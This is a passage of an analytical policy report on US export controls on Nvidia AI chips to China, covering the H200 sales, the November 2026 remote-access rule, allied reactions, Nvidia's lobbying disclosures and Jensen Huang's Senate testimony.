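The halt also cost Nvidia little. The company forecast revenue of $130 billion for the next quarter without any H200 sales to China. Huang returned on 23 November, so the halt may not last.

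### Chips in other countries that serve Chinese companies

H200 deliveries are only a small part of Nvidia's business with Chinese companies. A quarterly filing by Nvidia (2026) shows that customers with headquarters in China, including Hong Kong, bought $7.9 billion of its products in the quarter to 26 July. At least $7 billion of that was spent on products other than H200s. Nvidia's worldwide sales outside data centres, such as gaming and workstation cards, came to $7.2 billion, and Chinese customers are very unlikely to have bought nearly all of them. Some of the $7 billion was therefore probably spent on data-centre equipment that either needs no licence or was sold to Chinese server makers with customers abroad.

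Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. A company in Shanghai can rent processors in a Malaysian data centre, send its data over the internet and receive a trained model in return. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, this was legal because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, since no controlled goods change hands. Renting was still allowed as late as May 2026, when BIS (2026) reminded exporters in its guidance that they needed a licence to supply a Chinese company's own data centre abroad.

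BIS filed a rule to restrict this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The rule leaves most of the old advice in place and controls the chips instead, through the licence requirement for data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. Morrison Foerster adds several details:

- The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies after the chips arrive, even if its owner had no part in the original sale.
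- There is no minimum share of American content, so an operator can't escape the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies.
- Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, except to American companies that meet certain conditions.

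BIS wanted to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, according to the text quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The threshold suits that purpose. A Chinese company could still stay below it by renting 700 H200s from each of 20 unconnected data centres, 14,000 in all. Those chips would be useful for answering customers' questions but awkward for training one large model, because they could not exchange results quickly enough.

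The rule also revealed a dispute within the American government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which is a strange thing for an agency to announce about its own regulation.

A few days earlier, Bessent had complained that Lutnick's department was late to restrict sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, says Trump suggested Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing and said he understood "both sides of it."

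### The administration's reasons

In July 2025 officials gave two main reasons for allowing the H20. The first, which Lutnick put bluntly, was that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The second was that the decision was part of a trade bargain with China. Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip" in that spring's trade talks, and Lutnick tied its release to the supply of Chinese rare-earth magnets.

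The January 2026 rule refers in general terms to the benefits of American leadership in AI, and says its conditions should keep China's computing capability from exceeding America's. It does not mention that the president had discussed chips with Xi Jinping, or explain why selling H200s to China would help American leadership.

Beijing's behaviour gives some support to the argument about dependence, because Chinese officials evidently feared becoming dependent. But it also shows the limits of the policy, since the Chinese government could refuse the chips, or admit just enough to relieve a shortage while still steering companies towards Huawei. James reports that Chinese-made chips had taken most of the market by the time the H200s arrived.

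The bargain is hard to judge because nobody knows what China would have done without it. It did not end the dispute over minerals. In October 2025, less than three months after Washington agreed to license the H20, China announced much broader rare-earth controls. The truce that followed has held so far, and if Trump's account of Lutnick is right, fear of upsetting it may have delayed American enforcement.

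### The critics' reply

Critics object first that the sales give China more computing power. At $27,000 each, $3.3 billion would buy about 120,000 H200s, which can do as much arithmetic as 800,000 H20s. If all ten approved buyers had received 100,000 chips each, China would have had a million. That is about as many as the Ascend 910C processors Huawei could build from the chips it obtained from TSMC through Sophgo, and the H200 is faster. The 50 percent cap is tied to American purchases, so the number China may buy grows as Americans buy more.

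They also object to the payments. Charging 25 percent of the price doesn't make a dangerous chip sale to China any safer, and the government has no security reason to charge for a safe one. A tariff might reduce sales by raising the price, but companies as short of computing power as ByteDance would probably pay the higher price.

The tariff on $3.3 billion of H200s would raise about $800 million at most, which is trivial for the US Treasury and too small to have driven the policy. The precedent is a more reasonable worry, since other companies may conclude that they can buy permission for sales that security officials would refuse.

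Both parties now make versions of this case. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, called it "deeply disturbing" when anyone puts profit ahead of national security. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of boosting profits at the country's expense and asked why the government had let him (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott was talking mainly about smuggling and remote access, while Warren also objected to sales that the administration had licensed.

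### What the allies made of it

Allied governments have said very little in public about the H20 or the H200. Their clearest complaint about American chip policy was about the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could import. The European Commission objected at once, because the rule put some EU members in a less favoured group than others. Washington abandoned the rule that May amid protests from partners and allies, according to Morrison Foerster, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it. In that dispute the allies wanted more chips for themselves and were not objecting to sales to China.

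The claim that the reversal weakened the alliance is mostly inference. Fortune wrote in August 2025 that the revenue deal could shake up the whole system of export controls, and Martin's theory of sanctions gives good reason to agree. It holds that a leader persuades its allies partly by bearing costs itself, so it is hard for the United States to ask ASML to give up selling immersion machines to China while Washington takes a percentage of H200 sales there. Reagan's grain sales to the Soviet Union caused the same difficulty in the pipeline dispute.

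But no allied government appears to have cited Nvidia's sales as its reason for refusing a control. The Dutch objections to the MATCH Act are about American jurisdiction and the bill's breadth. The Netherlands and Japan have added no major equipment controls since the reversal, which fits the theory but has other possible explanations.

The Dutch have a stronger grievance over Nexperia. China retaliated against them, and the United States then suspended its subsidiaries rule as part of its own truce with Beijing. An ally that suffers retaliation over an American policy has to consider whether the president will trade that policy away.

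Defenders of the administration can argue that selling China chips while withholding the machines to make them could be a sensible way to keep it dependent, because an H200 will be out of date in a few years but a lithography machine can make chips for decades. Washington did keep its equipment controls throughout. An ally could accept that reasoning and still dislike that Nvidia gets the sales and the US government gets the tariff, while Washington asks ASML and Tokyo Electron to give up business.

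South Korea and Taiwan are better placed because their companies earn money from Nvidia's sales. TSMC makes the H200, and SK Hynix supplies memory for it. Their governments had little reason to complain when Washington allowed the exports. They also lost little when Nvidia stopped, because AI chips and memory were in such short supply.

The November rule may affect Japan more directly. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Chinese company Tencent was using thousands of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Osaka data centre through a Japanese company called Datasection. About 330 of Nvidia's B200s are enough to reach the new threshold. If the arrangement is still running, Datasection has until February to ask Washington for permission to keep serving Tencent.

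## What lobbying records and testimony show about the companies

Nvidia won permission to sell the H20 in July 2025 and the H200 that December, in a year when it reported far more lobbying than before. The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that lobby the US government to report each quarter how much they spent, which issues and bills they discussed, which agencies they contacted and who their lobbyists were. Foreign companies with lobbyists in Washington must report too, so the law covers ASML's American business as well as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

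### What Nvidia spent

Nvidia hired a Washington lobbying firm, Tiber Creek Group, in late October 2022, less than three weeks after BIS announced the first chip limits. Nvidia spent $6.19 million on lobbying from December 2022 to the end of 2025, about four-fifths of it in 2025, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

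| Period | Nvidia's reported lobbying spending |
|---|---|
| December 2022 to December 2023 | about $0.6 million |
| 2024 | $0.64 million |
| 2025 | about $5 million |
| January to June 2026 | $2.54 million |

The 2026 figure is the sum of $1.29 million from Nvidia's first-quarter report (Nvidia, 2026) and $1.25 million for the second quarter from *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

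The 2025 jump in Nvidia's reported lobbying spending probably exaggerates how much its lobbying grew. In early 2024, the only spending on record was $80,000 to each of two outside firms, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Spent Nearly A Million Dollars In Just 3 Months*. Nvidia already employed people to deal with the government, but it registered its own lobbyists in 2025 and from then on also had to count their salaries and other costs.

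CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* gives a higher total of nearly $10.5 million for the campaign, but Pritchard (2026), in *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings*, could not trace $3.7 million of that to any filing. Double counting could explain such differences. In a filing published by the U.S. Senate (2026), the lobbying firm BGR reported receiving $120,000 from Nvidia for the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's own total should already include that fee, so adding the two figures would count it twice.

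*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, may have the same problem. It reports that Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 22 percent more than in the second. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the companies' own totals for that quarter add up to only $4.4 million.

Nvidia's lobbying spending is small for a company of its size by any count. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its latest quarter, or more than $5 million every six minutes. In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent almost five times as much as Nvidia on lobbying, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, spent more than 1.5 times as much as Nvidia.

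### What the reports leave out

Lobbying reports give a single total for all subjects, so Nvidia's $1.29 million covered trade, energy, labour, the computer industry and defence. Under trade, Nvidia listed the annual defence bill and three others: the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips used over the internet. Nvidia did not have to break down its spending by bill or disclose whether it supported or opposed any of them.

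Comparisons of lobbying spending between companies are also rough. Nvidia calculates its spending using a tax-law definition that includes the costs of lobbying state governments and appealing to the public, while companies that use the other permitted definition leave those costs out.

The reports also leave out many of the people who try to persuade officials. The law counts an employee as a lobbyist only if they spend at least a fifth of their working time over three months on lobbying. Nvidia named five lobbyists in early 2026, including a former legislative director for Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee until 2025, and a former trade official who later worked in the first Trump White House. It did not name its chief executive, Jensen Huang, or its general counsel, Tim Teter. Yet CBS News, citing people familiar with Teter's communications, reported that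 he spoke several times a day to officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

The reports therefore don't include Huang's meetings with President Trump, or several of the favours listed by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence: a contribution to Trump's inauguration, a $1 million dinner at his Florida club, and a donation towards a White House ballroom. Huang also travelled with Trump to the Middle East and Britain. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Fuels Tech's $109 Million Lobbying Surge to Woo Trump* (2026) describes White House visits and flattery as part of a method that technology companies now use as routinely as lobbying.

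Promises of investment can matter more than lobbying or testimony. In April 2025 Nvidia said it would help build up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States over four years. Companies have commercial reasons for such plans, so nobody can say how much of the $500 billion was meant to please the president.

Companies also pay others to lobby for them. Teter sits on the board of the Semiconductor Industry Association, the main American chip lobby, and CBS News reported that he helped direct its lobbying. The association files its own reports, but they don't show which member asked for what. A shareholder resolution published by ICCR, a coalition of religious and other investors, asked Nvidia to disclose its payments for indirect lobbying and who received them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia gears up its influence in Washington, forming PAC*, Nvidia also formed a political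 action committee, which collects money from employees to give to candidates. Those donations appear in separate election records.

Lobbying reports also don't cover research funding, which goes to both sides of the debate over export controls. Technology companies help fund the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a critic of the controls. CSET, a Georgetown University centre whose researchers have often supported controls, started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic.

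American lobbying records don't cover allied governments, because foreign ministers don't have to register as lobbyists. The records can show some of what ASML did about the MATCH Act, but not the six months that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, spent lobbying against it.

### Different rivals, different demands

American companies want different things from export controls mainly because they have different rivals. Nvidia's main non-American competitor in China is Huawei. No agreement with the Netherlands or Japan would stop Huawei from taking Nvidia's customers, so Nvidia gains little from allied cooperation and asks for permission to sell there. AMD is in the same position.

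Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA also face Chinese competitors, but they lose many orders to Tokyo Electron and other companies in allied countries. If Washington won't let them sell to China, their next-best outcome is for it to stop those rivals from selling there too. This makes the toolmakers the natural corporate supporters of matching controls among allies, though they would presumably prefer to have their Chinese customers back. Micron has the simplest interest in strict equipment rules, because its Chinese competitors in memory, CXMT and YMTC, buy from the toolmakers.

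The Semiconductor Industry Association represents companies with conflicting interests. It has long asked for export controls that allied countries also adopt, a position that suits the toolmakers and does not hurt Nvidia until Washington applies it to AI chips.

Cloud companies buy chips and rent them out, so their positions vary from bill to bill. They dislike rules that limit where they can build data centres, but may welcome rules that put them ahead of Chinese buyers. Anthropic has publicly supported strict limits on chips for China, on grounds of national security. Those limits could also hold back the Chinese AI developers it competes with. Anthropic's lobbyists concentrated on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

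### The diffusion rule

In its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners, including the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy advanced chips fairly freely. China and other countries under an arms embargo remained barred. Most other countries were each limited to about 790 million TPP through 2027, or roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100s.

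Nvidia objected the same day. Ned Finkle, the executive who submits its lobbying reports, called the rule overreach and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. The Semiconductor Industry Association criticised it as rushed, and Oracle also attacked it. Microsoft asked the new administration to remove the caps on countries in the middle group. Anthropic supported the rule but suggested changes and warned about smuggling, giving examples that Nvidia dismissed as "tall tales".

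The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. This was Nvidia's broadest success, but other factors contributed. The European Commission and other foreign governments had protested, and Trump liked reversing Biden's policies. Trump was also visiting the Gulf that week, where he announced that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could buy Nvidia's chips, so enforcing a cap on sales to both countries would have been awkward. Nvidia's lobbying may have hastened the decision, but the administration would probably have dropped the rule without it.

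### US buyers first

The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate added to its version of the defence bill in October 2025, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other embargoed countries. Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) reports that Anthropic lobbied on the bill. Microsoft backed it publicly, and the Wall Street Journal reported that people at Amazon's cloud business had told Senate staff they supported it. The bill would have put Microsoft and Amazon ahead of Chinese buyers, and Amazon also designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's.

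Nvidia replied that the bill addressed a problem that didn't exist, because the company never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. That answer was reasonable for chips Nvidia had in stock but weaker for new ones, because chips for China need some of the same memory and the same TSMC production lines as chips for everyone else.

Congressional negotiators left the measure out of the final defence bill. On 3 December, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) called this a "massive lobbying win". Huang was on Capitol Hill that day to meet Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, as a photograph published by NOTUS shows, but the negotiators had already decided. The White House had urged Congress to reject the measure, and party leaders rarely add provisions to a defence bill that a president of their own party opposes.

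The bill's supporters got part of what they wanted within weeks. The January 2026 rule on H200s required exporters to certify that sales to China wouldn't delay any American order. This was close to the priority for American orders that Nvidia had fought in Congress, but the rule also allowed Nvidia to sell a much better chip, so the company had good reason to prefer it to the bill.

### The chip bills of 2026

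Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, shortly after Trump approved sales of the H200 chip to China. The bill would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January. The version that congressional leaders want in this year's defence bill would also bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

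The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to check their location. One method measures how quickly a chip responds to a coded message from a trusted server. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in Shanghai. A slow response is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, since a bad connection could also cause it. Companies would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place.

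Nvidia argued in August 2025 that hidden controls in its chips would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. Much of its argument was about switches that could turn chips off remotely, not tracking their location. But tracking was a real commercial problem for Nvidia, because Chinese regulators had just questioned the company about tracking in the H20, and a law requiring it would have confirmed their suspicions. AMD also lobbied on the bill, though its disclosure doesn't show which changes it wanted.

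Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had not publicly supported either bill until his endorsement on 3 December 2026, according to Political Wire, relaying Politico. Huang testified before the committee the same day.

### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, had bought large numbers of them from Nvidia. According to a company filing reported by Equibles, Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 11 November 2026 over his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, a suspicion he disputes. He returned to the post on 23 November. CBS News reports that he told senators he had spoken to Trump about coming back.

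He was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's hearing *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, scheduled for 3 December. Two days earlier he had answered questions in private from members of two House committees. Lying to Congress is a crime, so testimony is more reliable than a press release. Lawyers also prepare it carefully, so what a witness avoids promising can be informative.

In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang announced two new posts at Nvidia, a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, in addition to the board committee on export controls. The chief security officer will also report directly to him.

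Huang also pointed to Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia software that helps detect smuggling. When Nvidia announced such software a year earlier, installation was optional. A buyer who planned to divert chips would be unlikely to install it, which is a good argument for a legal requirement. Huang didn't mention the Chip Security Act, but he accepted that no company could stop smuggling alone and promised to share information with the government.

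In May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. He now believes that people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). CBS News reports that he still had "great confidence" in Nvidia's own customers. Both can be true, since Nvidia sells most chips to companies that build them into computers and resell them, but his account puts the blame further down the supply chain.

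His denial about Nvidia's sales was narrow. He said he believed Nvidia had never supplied restricted chips to a buyer it thought was passing them on to China or planned to. A company that asked its buyers too few questions could say the same. In the transcript published by Hendrix, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying repeatedly to the public and to investors.

Huang's position on policy changed less than his position on smuggling. He still argued that the world's AI systems should run on American technology, which has been Nvidia's main reason for wanting to sell in China. But he did not ask in his statement to resume H200 sales, and he said Nvidia's job was to "comply fully" with whatever the government decided. He also said America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. Giving America first access was the aim of the GAIN AI Act,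 which Nvidia had helped defeat a year before, though Huang offered it as a principle and not as a legal duty.

The hearing settled little about Megaspeed. Huang said he had not believed it was diverting chips and promised to investigate. Asked whether any federal official had questioned him about smuggling, he answered, "Not that I recall." Warren contrasted this with Trump's assurance that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct. If investigators have not questioned Huang, a lack of evidence isn't very reassuring. Megaspeed may not be the only difficult case. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. Selling to them may be legal, because a sale inside the United States isn't normally an export.

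During the hearing, Trump posted that the investigation into Nvidia should be "strong, tough, and concise", and that Huang should be free to carry on if it found nothing important. Senators demanded that Nvidia keep its records. Lutnick is due to testify on 17 December, and the committee authorised a subpoena in case he doesn't appear.

### Did lobbying change the decisions?

The amount a company spends on lobbying is almost no evidence of its influence. Issue One concluded that the technology companies' lobbying "spending paid off" in 2025, and *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* also treats the reversal on chips for China as a reward for big spenders. But Nvidia spent at about the same rate in the first half of 2026 as in 2025, and it has done much worse in Congress this year. Its spending also rose after the government threatened its sales, as one would expect of a company defending itself.

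Access to the president is a better explanation, and the timing of Huang's meetings with Trump partly supports it. They met a few days before Nvidia announced the return of the H20 in July 2025, and again on 3 December, five days before the H200 decision. Officials also defended the sales with Nvidia's argument about dependence on American technology.

Access to Trump had not protected Nvidia in April, however. Huang attended the dinner at Trump's club early that month, and within days officials told Nvidia that it needed an export licence for the H20. They made the requirement indefinite on 14 April, the day Nvidia announced its $500 billion plan.

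Trade talks with China changed more between April and July than Nvidia's access to Trump did. In April Trump was raising tariffs on China, and by July the two governments were exchanging concessions. The H200 decision also came less than six weeks after he met Xi Jinping in South Korea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip", which fits the explanation that trade talks drove the decisions, though he said this after the H20 decision. AMD got licences too, without Huang's closeness to the president, which suggests that the policy covered more than one favoured company, but AMD may also have benefited from Nvidia's efforts.

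One weakness of the trade bargain as an explanation is that Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 and held up the H200, which is a strange way to treat a concession they had bargained for. They may have wanted Washington to give up the principle of the controls more than they wanted the chips. Or Trump may have chosen a concession that Nvidia valued more than Beijing did, in which case lobbying influenced what he offered. Some politicians also favoured such sales on their merits. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told NOTUS that the US should sell China chips less powerful than its best.

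Trump probably wanted a deal with China whatever Nvidia did, and Huang probably helped persuade him that AI chips were safe to offer. Nvidia has had much less success with people who don't share Trump's interest in a deal. Mast's committee voted almost unanimously for his bill, and the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule on remote access.

The distinction matters to the allies because a chip sale that depends on the president can return with the next trade deal, which a Dutch minister has no way to predict. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, Nvidia would have to get a law changed, not just persuade the president. Washington would then be asking ASML to give up sales while Nvidia, the largest US chip company, was under a similar ban, at least for the first 18 months.
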